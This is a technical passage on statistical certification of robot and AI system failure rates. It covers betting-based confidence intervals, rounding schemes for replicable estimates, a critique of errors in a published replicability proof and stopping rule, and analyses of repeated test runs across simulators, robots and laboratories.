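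Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get narrower intervals by treating every possible value of the risk as a game. For a candidate value m, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the true risk is m. After outcome yₜ, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the wealth becomes

Mₜ(m) = Mₜ₋₁(m) · (1 + λₜ·(yₜ − m)).

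The gambler chooses the stake λₜ before seeing yₜ. A positive stake wins money if there is a failure, and a negative stake wins money if there isn't. The stake must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m so that the gambler's wealth can't become negative.

If the true risk is m, then yₜ − m averages zero and the game is fair, whatever the stakes. In a fair game, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, a result known as *Ville's inequality* (1939). To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The expected wealth is still 1, so the chance of reaching 20 can't be more than 1/20, because that outcome alone would then bring the expected wealth above 1.

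The tester plays all the games on the same outcomes and rejects any value m for which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ. The remaining values form the interval. It can miss the true risk only if the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ in the one fair game, where m equals the true risk. This happens with probability at most δ over the whole programme.

### Eight pushes

Suppose a robot is pushed eight times and falls only on the sixth push. With δ = 0.05, the tester rejects a candidate risk m when the wealth from betting against it reaches 20. To find an upper limit on the risk, the gambler always stakes λ = −0.5/(1 − m), so each fall halves the wealth. For m = 0.6, the stake is −1.25, and a push without a fall multiplies the wealth by 1 + 1.25 × 0.6 = 1.75. The bet is fair if the risk is 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1.

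| Push | Outcome | Wealth for m = 0.5 | Wealth for m = 0.6 | Wealth for m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no fall | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| 2 | no fall | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4.69 |
| 3 | no fall | 3.38 | 5.36 | 10.17 |
| 4 | no fall | 5.06 | 9.38 | 22.04 (rejected) |
| 5 | no fall | 7.59 | 16.41 | |
| 6 | fall | 3.80 | 8.21 | |
| 7 | no fall | 5.70 | 14.36 | |
| 8 | no fall | 8.54 | 25.13 (rejected) | |

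The tester can rule out 0.7 after four pushes and 0.6 after eight. The upper limit is 0.58, the value at which the wealth is exactly 20. To get a lower limit as well, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the starting money between a gambler who bets on a lower risk and one who bets on a higher risk. With an even split, each gambler has to multiply their share by 40 to reach 20, which raises the upper limit to 0.64.

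Chen and Weng (2026) drew this sequence with a true probability of 0.55 in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. The draw was unlucky, because an outcome with that probability occurs at most once in eight tests only about 2% of the time. The betting interval still contains 0.55. The textbook t-interval from the same eight outcomes ends at 0.42, and after the first five outcomes it has zero width.

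Betting also works with importance sampling if the tester knows the largest possible weight and divides every outcome by it. In the example with side pushes, 820 tests without a side fall can't rule out risks below about 0.02, even with the largest stakes, so the interval is wide but contains 0.004.

The tester can also stop at a chosen relative precision. If the interval runs from L to U, the estimate 2LU/(L + U) is within a fraction (U − L)/(U + L) of any value in it. A tester who stops when this fraction reaches 0.3 has a relative error of at most 30% with probability 1 − δ. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) aims for this kind of guarantee. The confidence level remains valid under this stopping rule, but the number of tests is still random, so the tester can't fix the budget in advance.

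### Using simulators to choose the stakes

Any stakes give a valid interval, but good ones narrow it faster. The best stakes depend on the true mean and variance of the outcomes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimate the mean and variance from earlier outcomes, but there are few of these at the beginning. Chen and Weng take the mean and variance from a bank of simulators instead.

Each simulator supplies a predicted mean and variance. Before every real test, the method averages the predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have matched the real outcomes so far. If the averages are μ and v, the stake against candidate m is

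λ = κ(μ − m) / (v + (μ − m)²),

where κ is at most 1 and sets how boldly to bet. The method then trims the stake so that no single outcome can wipe out the wealth.

If the simulators predict a risk of 0.1, then v = 0.09, and with κ = 1 the stake against m = 0.6 is −1.47. Each push without a fall multiplies the wealth by 1.88, so the tester can reject 0.6 after five such pushes instead of eight. If the simulators wrongly predicted 0.9, the gambler would bet on a fall and lose nearly all the wealth on the first push without one, and 0.6 would stay in the interval for much longer.

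Inaccurate simulators therefore widen the intervals without reducing their coverage. Chen and Weng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the series contains the true mean, however inaccurate the bank is. Simulated results affect only the stakes and never enter the wealth as outcomes. The proof requires the tester to set each stake before seeing the outcome it is bet on, so they can't revise the bank afterwards and recalculate.

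Chen and Weng tried the method on artificial data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, recorded runs of a mobile robot arm, and a four-legged robot struck by a swinging steel ball. The method's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32.3% with 30 samples or fewer, and 10% with ten or fewer. Since an interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, a 32.3% reduction is about what doubling the number of tests would achieve.

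The other methods include classic inequalities and recent proposals, so the averages don't measure how much the simulators add to ordinary betting. Chen and Weng left the t-test out of the averages because it doesn't guarantee coverage, though it sometimes gave narrower intervals. They had no matching simulators for the recorded arm runs and the four-legged robot, and used artificial distributions instead. A deliberately biased bank still reduced the width by 22.9% on average, but the spread was 60 percentage points, so it probably widened the intervals in some comparisons.

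### What two testers can agree on

If two testers each build such an interval, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ both intervals contain the true risk and therefore overlap. This holds even if the testers stop at different times, use different simulators or choose different stakes. If they overlap and neither interval is wider than 2τ, their midpoints are at most 2τ apart, which gives approximate repeatability without rounding. The endpoints still differ because they depend on each tester's own outcomes.

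They can also pass a system when the whole interval is below the legal limit and fail it when the whole interval is above. As with the "undecided" zone described earlier, opposite verdicts are then very unlikely (the probability is at most 2δ), but a system exactly at the limit will probably never get a verdict.

An unsafe system has at most a probability δ of ever passing in one continuous run, so a manufacturer gains little by prolonging the test. But ten separate runs, each started from scratch, could raise that probability to nearly 10δ. A regulator can prevent this by requiring each run to start with the wealth left at the end of the previous one, so that all the outcomes count towards a single interval.

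## A later proposal that drops the random offset

The importance sampling method that Capito and colleagues propose requires a shared random offset and the divergence between p and q. The public code for Feng and colleagues' driving simulator does not give enough information to calculate that divergence. In 2025, Weng and colleagues (the three researchers behind the importance sampling proposal and a fourth) proposed a method that requires neither the offset nor the divergence.

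### How the method works

The method can be added to any procedure that estimates the average of a bounded outcome. The outcome can be whether a test fails, which gives a failure rate, or a measurement such as a robot arm's positioning error in millimetres. Weng and colleagues call the party that sets up the programme the initiator and anyone who repeats it a replicator.

1. The initiator writes down the nominal distribution, the outcome to measure, the largest value R that a weighted outcome can take, and the required accuracy and repeatability.
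2. The initiator calculates a cell width α and cuts the scale into cells. Any cells of this width will do, including ones set by hand, as long as everyone uses the same ones.
3. Each party runs tests until a formula based on the variance of its own outcomes indicates that the estimate is accurate enough.
4. Each party reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its estimate.

The parties don't have to draw their conditions the same way. One can sample from p, another can use importance sampling, and a third can adjust q as results come in.

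Three theorems support the method. Below, γ is the tolerance of the unrounded estimate (τ′ in the earlier rounding procedure), and δ and ρ replace the paper's c and β. According to Theorem 1, if the unrounded estimate is within γ of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, then the rounded estimate is within γ + α/2 of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This is correct, and the earlier procedure relies on the same step.

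Theorem 2 states that two parties' reports match, except with probability ρ, if

α = 2γ · [(1 − δ) − √((1 − δ)² − (1 − ρ))] / (1 − δ).

Theorem 3 gives the stopping rule. With V for the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, a party stops at the first n for which

γ ≥ √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R²·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

For δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, Theorem 2 gives α = 1.43γ. A total tolerance of 0.05 then allows γ = 0.029 and cells 0.042 wide. Even by Hoeffding's bound, an estimate accurate to within γ takes 3,114 tests, compared with 193,124 for the procedure with a random offset.

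### An error in the integral

The saving comes from a mistake in the proof of Theorem 2. Weng and colleagues start from the chance that two estimates a distance d apart share a cell, which is (α − d)/α under a random offset. They then average this over the possible distances, using

P(distance ≤ d) = (4γd − d²)/(4γ²).

Differentiating gives the density of d, so the chance of a match is

∫ (α − d)/α · (4γ − 2d)/(4γ²) dd, taken from 0 to α.

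Multiplying out (α − d)(4γ − 2d) and integrating gives 2γα² − α³/3. Dividing by 4γ²α gives

(6γα − α²)/(12γ²).

The paper instead gives (4γα − α²)/(4γ²), which is the chance that the two estimates are less than α apart. But two estimates that close can still fall in different cells. At α = 2γ, the paper's formula gives 1, while the correct one gives 2/3. At α = 4γ, the paper's formula gives 0, although wider cells can only make matches more likely.

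In the example, where α = 1.43γ, the correct value is 0.54. Multiplying by (1 − δ)², the chance that both estimates are within γ of the truth, gives 53% instead of the claimed 90%. Reaching 90% would require cells about 8.2γ wide, even if the rest of the proof were sound.

### Estimates can be further apart than assumed

The formula for the distance describes two independent estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere within γ of the true value. This is not the worst case, although Weng and colleagues argue that no other arrangement has fewer close pairs. If each estimate is exactly γ too low half the time and γ too high the other half, only half of pairs are within γ of each other, whereas the formula, taken as a worst case, implies at least three quarters. If one party's sampling method tended to err low and the other's high, nearly every pair could be almost 2γ apart.

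Averages of many tests usually fall near the true value, so two testers' averages tend to be closer together than the formula assumes. This reduces disagreement, but not enough. With 3,114 tests, cells 0.042 wide and a random offset, two testers would still disagree about 24% of the time at a true risk of 0.5 and about 15% of the time at 0.1.

### Fixed cells

The expression (α − d)/α is valid only if the offset is random. With fixed cells, a boundary either separates two given estimates or it doesn't. The proof therefore depends on the random offset, which the method makes optional.

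Without the random offset, the chance that two testers' estimates match depends on how close the true risk is to a cell boundary. If two testers each run 3,114 tests on a system with a true risk of 0.1, they disagree about 0.02% of the time when that risk lies in the middle of a cell and about half the time when it lies on a boundary. Repeated matches on one system are therefore little evidence that estimates will match on another.

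No other choice of fixed cells would make Theorem 2 true. The chance that two testers' reports match is at most the probability of the most common report. So if 90% of pairs matched for every system, each system would have one accurate report that came up at least 90% of the time. Dixon and colleagues proved that this is impossible without shared random numbers.

Fixed cells of this width do guarantee a short list, because accurate estimates span a range of 2γ, which can touch at most three cells that are 1.43γ wide.

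The number of tests also suggests that something is wrong. Theorem 2 never gives cells wider than 2γ, so the total tolerance is never more than 2γ. If the theorem were right, testers could get exact agreement by halving their tolerance and running only about four times as many tests. For τ = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the method would need about 4,770 tests, but the lower bound that Impagliazzo and colleagues proved for any method is about 111,000, using the constant derived earlier.

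### Confidence in repeatability and accuracy

Theorem 2 requires (1 − δ)² to be at least 1 − ρ. As the constant estimate showed earlier, this is a condition of the formula, not a general limit on confidence in repeatability. It arises because the proof counts a match only when both estimates are within γ of the true value. Two estimates outside that range can also share a cell, and they often do if the cells are wide. Suppose testers run 1,060 tests on a system with a true risk of 0.1 and round the results to cells 0.5 wide with a shared random offset. Their reports match about 98% of the time, but only about 4% of the reports are within 0.005 of the true risk.

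### The empirical Bernstein bound

The stopping rule is the more useful part of the proposal, though it also needs repairs. Where Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest possible variance, the *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the variance seen in the tests. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved the version that Weng and colleagues adapt. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the true mean is above the observed average by at most

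√(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

except with probability δ.

The proof starts from Bennett's inequality, an older bound that uses the true variance W and has ln(1/δ)/(3n) as its second term. Maurer and Pontil show that √W is at most √V + √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing √W with this limit adds at most 2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1), and adding the 2 to the 1/3 from Bennett's second term gives the 7/3 in the result. Since either inequality can fail, the proof allows each one half the error probability, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ).

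This bound covers errors in only one direction. For a two-sided interval, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) uses ln(4/δ), whereas Weng and colleagues keep ln(2/δ). At δ = 0.01, the correction raises the logarithm from 5.30 to 5.99.

Suppose the true risk is 0.01 and the tester wants a tolerance of 0.005 with δ = 0.01. The two-sided bound requires about 9,500 tests, compared with 106,000 for Hoeffding's bound. For a system that fails half the time, it requires about 125,000, 18% more than Hoeffding's. When the risk is 0.01, having to estimate the variance nearly doubles the number of tests, from about 4,900 with a known variance, though the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the overall effect as relatively small.

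The second term also prevents the premature stopping that affects rules based on the half-width. If the first tests produce no failures, V is zero, but the second term still requires at least 2,800 tests.

### Errors in the stopping rule

Outcomes with importance weights can range from 0 to R instead of 0 to 1. To apply the bound, a tester divides every outcome by R and multiplies the resulting error limit by R. The R cancels in the first term because dividing the outcomes by R also divides their standard deviation by R. The second term becomes 7R·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). It contains R rather than R² because both terms must have the same units. If the outcomes were positioning errors in millimetres, R² would add an area to a length. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of game-playing agents, rescales a related bound in the same way.

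The printed rule stops too early when R is below 1 and requires more tests than necessary when R is above 1. In the driving simulator, Weng and colleagues set R = 0.0001, γ = 3 × 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01. If the outcomes hardly vary, the printed rule can stop after 43 tests, while the corrected rule needs about 412,000. The largest weighted outcome in their experiments was 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, and using that as R would reduce the number of tests the corrected rule needs to about 1,400. But the bound requires a limit that no outcome can exceed, and the largest observed value doesn't establish such a limit.

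For a robot arm with R = 6 mm, γ = 0.1 mm and δ = 0.05, the printed rule requires about 3,100 tests. The reported trials ended after about 600 tests, which is possible under the corrected rule. The square may therefore be a misprint that was in the paper but not in the code for that experiment.

A more basic problem is that Maurer and Pontil's bound applies when the number of tests is chosen in advance. Weng and colleagues instead recalculate it as results arrive and stop at the first n that satisfies it, and these repeated checks weaken the guarantee. Other researchers have adapted the bound to this use. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) describes a stopping algorithm, which Volodymyr Mnih and Csaba Szepesvári helped develop, that keeps the relative error within a chosen limit with a stated probability.

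The outcomes also have to be independent. Maurer and Pontil's theorem allows each test to have a different distribution, so a tester may switch between several versions of q on a schedule fixed beforehand. If the tester chooses the next q after looking at earlier outcomes, the tests are no longer independent and the theorem doesn't apply. The betting intervals described earlier can handle this case. They require each weighted outcome to average to the true risk given everything that came before, which holds as long as every q gives each failing condition some chance of appearing. They also require a limit R that covers every q the tester might use.

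### Restoring the guarantee

With a random offset and wider cells, the method does give a valid guarantee. By the earlier rounding argument, two reports then differ with probability at most 2γ/α + 2δ. Setting this equal to ρ gives

α = 2γ/(ρ − 2δ).

For δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the cells have to be 25γ wide instead of 1.43γ. Impagliazzo and colleagues use this rule, which doesn't require the testers to sample in the same way. It also works for more than two testers, because any number of accurate estimates fit within the same range of 2γ. All k testers therefore report the same value except with probability at most kδ + 2γ/α, which is 13% for five testers and the same cells. For k testers, Weng and colleagues suggest changing (1 − δ)² to (1 − δ)ᵏ in their formula, but it still contains the faulty integral.

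The variance-based stopping rule can then reduce the number of tests for systems that rarely fail. For τ = 0.05, the unrounded estimate must be within 0.0037 of the true risk. Suppose the tester samples from p and checks the results at ten sample sizes fixed in advance, starting at about 540 and doubling up to about 277,000. Each check gets a tenth of δ. The first nine use the two-sided empirical Bernstein bound, and the last uses Hoeffding's bound, which is always tight enough at that sample size.

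| True risk | Tests with checks at ten sizes | Tests with Hoeffding's bound alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 35,000 | 193,124 |
| 0.1 | about 139,000 | 193,124 |
| 0.5 | about 277,000 | 193,124 |

The tester knows the cap before starting, so the programme is reliable as well as repeatable. Systems that fail about half the time need 43% more tests than before, but a regulator who expects most products to rarely fail would need fewer tests overall.

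If the parties don't need to work independently, the division between initiator and replicator also suggests a scheme that needs far fewer tests. The initiator tests first, publishes an estimate and centres a cell 4γ wide on it. A replicator whose estimate is within 2γ of the published one then reports the same number, which happens with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each party needs only 1,060 tests. The lower bound doesn't apply, because the cells depend on the initiator's estimate. In effect, the replicator checks whether the published estimate is plausible, and any difference smaller than 0.10 goes unreported.

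## Repeated test runs in simulation and on robots

Neither robotics method has the guarantee its designers claim, because their proofs contain errors, so the case for using them depends more on experiments. Capito and colleagues ran whole test programmes many times on the same system and compared the reports. Weng and colleagues later did the same with their own method. In every experiment with rounding, all or nearly all of the reports matched.

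| System | Runs compared | Tests per run | Cell width | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum, three controllers | 100 per controller | 145,800 | 0.143 | all |
| Simulated two-legged robot, two controllers | 35 per controller | 10,939 | 0.286 | all |
| Humanoid robot placing its hand | 200 against one baseline | 598 to 601 | 0.189 mm | 196 |
| Driving simulator | 100 pairs | up to about 150 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 95 pairs |
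| Humanoid walking, simulated | 40 | 442 to about 650 | 0.076 | all |
| Humanoid walking, real | 2 | 240 and 222 | 0.076 | both |

### A driving simulator without rounding

Both papers begin with NADE, Feng and colleagues' driving simulator, in which surrounding cars make dangerous moves more often than in ordinary traffic. Capito and colleagues tested one vehicle in the simulator 100 times and got 100 different unrounded risk estimates.

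That result is less alarming than it sounds, because unrounded estimates rarely match exactly. Weng and colleagues, who show the same runs in pairs, report a stopping threshold of 0.03 for the relative half-width. If the stopping rule worked as intended, most of the estimates were within about 3% of the true crash rate.

The number of tests varied much more. The longest run for this vehicle took nearly 90,000 tests, while the longest run for one of the two worse drivers that Capito and colleagues added took only about 4,000.

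### A pendulum with three controllers

Capito and colleagues first tried their own method, Algorithm 3, on a simulated pendulum, a one-metre rod with a one-kilogram mass at its end. A controller uses a motor at the pivot to keep the rod upright. Each test starts the pendulum moving at up to 0.9 metres per second in either direction, and the controller fails if it can't bring the rod back upright. Most starts are slow under the nominal distribution, and the importance distribution produces more fast ones.

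Algorithm 3 required 145,800 tests per run with a tolerance of 0.1, an allowed disagreement of 40% and a highest possible risk of 0.3. Capito and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of three controllers. For each controller, all 100 reports were identical and within 0.1 of the true risk.

They knew the true risk because only the starting speed varies in this example. Testing the full range of speeds in steps of 0.002 metres per second takes about 900 tests, less than 1% of the number in a single run of Algorithm 3. This method is impractical when many conditions vary at once, as in traffic.

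For comparison, they also ran ordinary importance sampling 100 times per controller, stopping at a relative half-width of 0.001, which is an interval of about ±0.0003 at a risk of 0.3. These estimates all differed, which Capito and colleagues present as a failure of repeatability. A rounded report, however, can differ from its underlying estimate by 0.07, so an engineer who wanted to know the pendulum's risk would be better off with any of the unrounded estimates.

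### Why all 100 reports matched

Perfect agreement is expected from runs this long, even though the settings guaranteed only that 60% of pairs would match. At a risk of 0.3, a plain estimate from 145,800 tests has a standard deviation of about 0.0012, and sampling failures more often should not increase it much. A hundred such estimates typically span about 0.006, while the cells are 0.143 wide. A boundary falls inside that span for only about 4% of offsets, and for the other 96%, all 100 runs give the same number.

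*PINT* (2026), a paper on a model for controlling robot arms, reports unrounded results that bunch in this way. Three evaluations of the same trained model, each with 5,000 simulated attempts, gave success rates of 68.34%, 68.66% and 68.90%. The rates all differ, but they would fall in the same cell at nearly every offset if the cells were as wide as the pendulum's. Rounding to whole percentages would change the first to 68% and the other two to 69%.

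The 300 pendulum runs also tested at most three offsets, although the promised 60% is an average over all possible offsets. All 100 runs on each controller must have used the same offset, because a new one would have changed the midpoints.

### A two-legged robot

The second system was Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot that can walk only forwards and backwards. In each test, the robot reached a steady speed, and then a force of up to 80 newtons pushed it back and forth. One controller used a simplified physical model of walking, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

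Capito and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.2, the allowed disagreement to 40% and the highest possible risk to 0.35. Each run took 10,939 tests, and all 35 runs on each controller gave the same report. Nobody knows the true risks, so the experiment could not check accuracy.

With these settings, though, no tests are necessary. If every system in the class has a risk between 0 and 0.35, a tester who always reports 0.175 is never wrong by more than 0.175, which is within the tolerance, and any two testers who do this agree. The Rabbit experiment therefore can't show that the method achieves anything that always reporting 0.175 wouldn't.

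The comparison runs on Rabbit illustrate a practical problem with ranking two controllers from a single run on each. Capito and colleagues ran ordinary importance sampling 35 times on each controller, stopping each run at a relative half-width of 0.13, and compared every run on one controller with every run on the other. The learned controller appeared safer in 35 of the 1,225 pairings (2.9%), although the other results indicate that it was the riskier one.

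The pairings are not independent, since each run appears in 35 of them. A single outlying run ranked wrongly against all 35 runs on the other controller would produce exactly 35 wrong rankings. So the experiment shows that such reversals happen, but 2.9% is a poor estimate of how often.

Rounding both results with the same offset would turn most of these reversals into ties. But estimates in different cells would be reported at least 0.143 apart, even if the true risks were nearly equal.

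### How many tests would have been enough

The plain rounding procedure, which doesn't use importance sampling, would have met the same requirements with far fewer tests. For an error probability of 0.01, its formula gives 3,494 tests for the pendulum and 874 for Rabbit. Algorithm 3 used about 42 and 13 times as many.

Agreement would have remained high with these smaller samples. At the highest risks allowed, two runs would disagree roughly 6% of the time, averaged over offsets, well below the permitted 40%. Reports from 100 runs would no longer almost always be identical, but the method does not guarantee identical reports.

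Neither experiment shows that Algorithm 3 can handle rare failures, which are the reason for using importance sampling, because tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 are far too coarse for them. Estimating a risk of 0.001 to within half its value with the plain formula would require 140 million tests at the same ρ and δ. An experiment on a pendulum with a risk of up to 0.3 doesn't show whether importance sampling could reduce that number while keeping both guarantees, which is what matters in practice.

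### Placing a humanoid's hand

Weng and colleagues also repeated a physical measurement, using a version of the ISO 9283 test of how precisely an industrial robot arm returns to the same point. They ran it three times on an industrial arm and three times on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 mm in all three runs, with differences only beyond the fifth decimal place, while the humanoid's averages varied noticeably.

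In the larger experiment, the humanoid moved its hand to a random target and back to a reference point near its torso, pausing for at least three seconds at each. ISO 9283 recommends 20 to 50 repetitions. Weng and colleagues did 200 runs of 700 repetitions each, and the averages still varied between runs.

They then ran their own method once as a baseline and repeated it 200 times. Each run stopped after 598 to 601 tests, and 196 of the repeats gave the same report as the baseline. Across both sets of runs, the pauses alone add up to more than 430 hours of robot time.

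The settings were supposed to guarantee 90% agreement. Once the integral in the proof is corrected, they support only about 59% if the estimates are spread evenly over the allowed range. The observed 98% agreement doesn't show that the proof is right, because the averages were almost certainly much closer together than they would be if spread evenly over that range.

If the runs followed the correctly scaled stopping rule, ending at 600 tests implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 mm for single measurements. If successive measurements were independent, the average of 600 has a standard deviation of about 0.005 mm. The cells were 0.189 mm wide, so if their boundaries were randomly offset from the true mean, the averages of two runs would fall in different cells only about 3% of the time. Any drift in the robot between runs would raise this percentage.

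The four exceptions suggest that the true average was about 0.01 mm from a boundary. Under the same assumptions, about 2% of runs would cross a boundary at that distance. If the boundary had been exactly at the true average, about half the repeats would have differed from the baseline.

Comparing every repeat with a single baseline also makes the agreement look slightly better. If the four exceptions all fell in the same neighbouring cell, about 96% of all possible pairs of runs match, compared with 98% of the pairs that include the baseline. If the baseline had been one of the unusual runs, nearly all the repeats would have disagreed with it.

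The method's usefulness also depends on the robot. The method's total tolerance here was 0.195 mm, more than ten times the industrial arm's average displacement, so a much worse arm could get the same report with these settings. The industrial arm's unrounded results were already consistent enough for most purposes.

### The driving simulator with rounding

Weng and colleagues also added rounding and their variance-based stopping rule to the driving simulator. They ran 100 pairs of programmes, and the two estimates matched in 95 of them. They report that the longest run with rounding needed about 600 times fewer tests than the longest run without it. By that ratio, the longest run with rounding took about 150 tests, or 60 kilometres of simulated driving.

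A programme that short would be practical on a test track. Weng and colleagues compare it with the 134 emergency braking scenarios in a protocol from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. They suggest that the simulator could develop into a regulatory test for automated vehicles.

However, the stated settings don't justify stopping so early. The 412,000 tests that the correctly scaled stopping rule needs would cover 165,000 kilometres.

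The results are also hard to reconcile with the unrounded runs. The longest new run had about one-eightieth as many tests as the average old one, so its margin of error should have been about nine times as wide (the square root of 80), or 27% of the crash rate. Yet Weng and colleagues report that every estimate was within about 3% of their reference value. If outcomes varied as much as before, two estimates from 150 tests would fall in the same cell only about 5% of the time.

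Something other than rounding must have made the new runs more alike, because rounding is applied after the tests and adds no information about the vehicle. Reusing random numbers would have that effect, and so would a change in how the simulator scores each test.

Some evidence suggests that the scoring changed. The largest weighted outcome was 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, only about twice the estimated crash rate, so roughly half the tests or more must have contributed to the estimate. In contrast, only 4.6% of Feng and colleagues' original tests of a similar vehicle ended in a crash. Rerunning the code with new random numbers and recording each test's outcome could settle the matter. Without that, the 95 matches are weak evidence for the method, and the saving needs another justification.

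The reference value isn't precise enough to confirm that the estimates are accurate either. It comes from Feng and colleagues' simulations of ordinary traffic, which established the crash rate only to within about 30%. That margin is roughly nine times the tolerance Weng and colleagues wanted to check.

### Walking in simulation and in the laboratory

The last experiment checked whether testers who sample differently can still agree. In each test, the humanoid received a random command for its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. Its score, from 0 to 1, measured how far its movement over the last three seconds differed from the command, with higher scores for larger errors.

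Weng and colleagues ran four sampling methods in simulation, ten times each. One drew commands from the nominal distribution, one used a fixed importance distribution, and two adjusted their importance distribution after every 10 or 30 tests. All 40 runs produced an estimate of 0.47. Sampling from the nominal distribution took up to 650 tests, while the most efficient adaptive version took 442.

The 40 matches probably involved some luck. Judging by when the runs stopped, the unrounded averages had a standard deviation of about 0.01. Forty such averages typically span about 0.045, and the cells were 0.076 wide. More than half of the possible cell positions would therefore have put a boundary among the results, producing two different reports.

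On the real robot, a run with the fixed importance distribution took 240 tests over three days, and an adaptive run took 222 tests in one day. The runs were seven days apart, and the team recalibrated the motion-capture cameras before each one. Both runs gave an estimate of 0.39. This is the most realistic comparison in either paper, since the procedure, the day and the calibration all differed. But a single matching pair is weak evidence of repeatability, because even a method whose runs agree only half the time would have a 50% chance of producing one.

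The formal guarantees don't support Weng and colleagues' claim that the difference between 0.47 and 0.39 shows a clear gap between simulation and reality. Each reported score may be off by 0.078, so both true scores could be 0.43. The reported scores are also one cell width apart, so the estimates behind them could be almost equal but lie on either side of a cell boundary.

A real gap is still likely, because some of the 40 runs would probably have crossed the boundary if the simulated score had been very close to it. But the unrounded averages would have given a direct estimate of the gap's size.

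### What repeats by one team leave out

Most of these experiments repeat one programme many times on very few systems. The limits of that design follow from a calculation in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, which concerns robots that open doors and drawers in randomly arranged shelves. If a robot attempts each task J times in each of K arrangements, the variance of its average score is

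(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² is the variance between arrangements and B/J comes from chance within an arrangement. More attempts reduce only B/J, so the variance never falls below σ²/K unless the tester adds arrangements.

The same holds for measuring agreement, where an "arrangement" is a combination of a robot and a set of rounding cells, and an attempt is a comparison between two runs. The hand-placing experiment had 200 comparisons but only one arrangement. It measured agreement quite precisely for that robot and those cells, but gave almost no information about how much agreement would vary with other robots or cells.

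A better design would use a new system or a new offset for every pair of runs. About 400 such pairs would be enough to measure a disagreement rate of 10% to within three percentage points. For failure rates, a computer can do this in seconds by simulating systems that fail with known probabilities. Weng and colleagues could also reuse their data from the hand-placing runs by sliding the cell boundaries across the 200 recorded averages and counting the matches at each position. This would show how much the 98% depended on where the boundaries were.

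Agreement rates also need to be compared with the rates expected by chance. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, describes rerunning the same failed task with a fresh copy of the model. The pass-or-fail result was the same in 54 of 60 pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 52 of 72 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the paper cites as confirming high reproducibility. But two independent attempts would also agree about 90% of the time if each had a 95% chance of success, and about 72% of the time if each had an 83% chance, so high agreement may only mean that most attempts end the same way.

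In the experiments by Capito, Weng and their colleagues, each comparison used one team's equipment and code, and no second laboratory took part. The shelf benchmark involved two laboratories, but each tested a different robot, so it can't show whether two laboratories would get the same result for the same robot.

Experience with other robots suggests that the people running the tests can greatly affect the results. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service for testing robot control models on real arms, and states that a measured success rate can change from 0% to 100% between runs, even with the same objects, task and model.

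To find out why, they had three kinds of testers run the same two tasks. Experienced testers, who had also collected the training data, tried to reproduce the starting positions seen in training. Newcomers had only the written instructions, and their results were less stable. The models' own developers, who were trying to get good results, achieved higher success rates. They had found positions from which the robot tended to succeed and kept placing objects there.

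No rounding method can correct for this, because such testers are effectively sampling from different distributions. Yakefu and colleagues now overlay a reference image on the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. They found that results were more stable with this method than with experienced testers. However, every model is then tested on the same fixed set of starting positions, so part of the agreement comes from those shared conditions.

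They also describe a procedure for comparing models. The tester sets up the scene first, and the system then picks a model at random without telling the tester which. The tester therefore can't favour a model, and changes in lighting or equipment during the session affect all the models alike on average. Chance can still reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models, as it did with Rabbit's controllers.

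## Repeated evaluations of deployed AI systems

At RoboChallenge, different testers got different success rates from the same robot models, and more attempts per tester would not have made their results agree. Institutes that test language models have the same problem. Metrologists handle it by separating the variance within each laboratory from the variance between laboratories.

### Within and between laboratories

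Suppose each laboratory's set-up shifts the failure rate it measures, perhaps because its floor is slippery or its operators push harder than others do. Write σ_L for the standard deviation of these shifts across laboratories and σ_W² for the variance of a single test outcome. An estimate from n tests in one laboratory then has variance

σ_L² + σ_W²/n.

More tests shrink only the second term. Take a robot with a true risk of falling of 0.10, and let σ_L be 0.02.

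| Tests per laboratory | Standard deviation within a laboratory | Standard deviation between laboratories | Standard deviation of the difference between two laboratories' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,060 | 0.0092 | 0.02 | 0.0311 |
| 10,600 | 0.0029 | 0.02 | 0.0286 |
| 193,124 | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.0283 |

Running 182 times as many tests brings the two laboratories' estimates only 9% closer. Rounding with a shared offset doesn't solve the problem either. With 193,124 tests each and cells 0.0926 wide, the laboratories would disagree about 24% of the time instead of the guaranteed 10%, because the guarantee assumes both measure the same risk.

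Adding laboratories works much better. The average of four laboratories with 1,060 tests each has a standard deviation of 0.011, compared with 0.020 for one laboratory with 193,124 tests. (A bias that all laboratories share remains in the average.)

### Three institutes test one model

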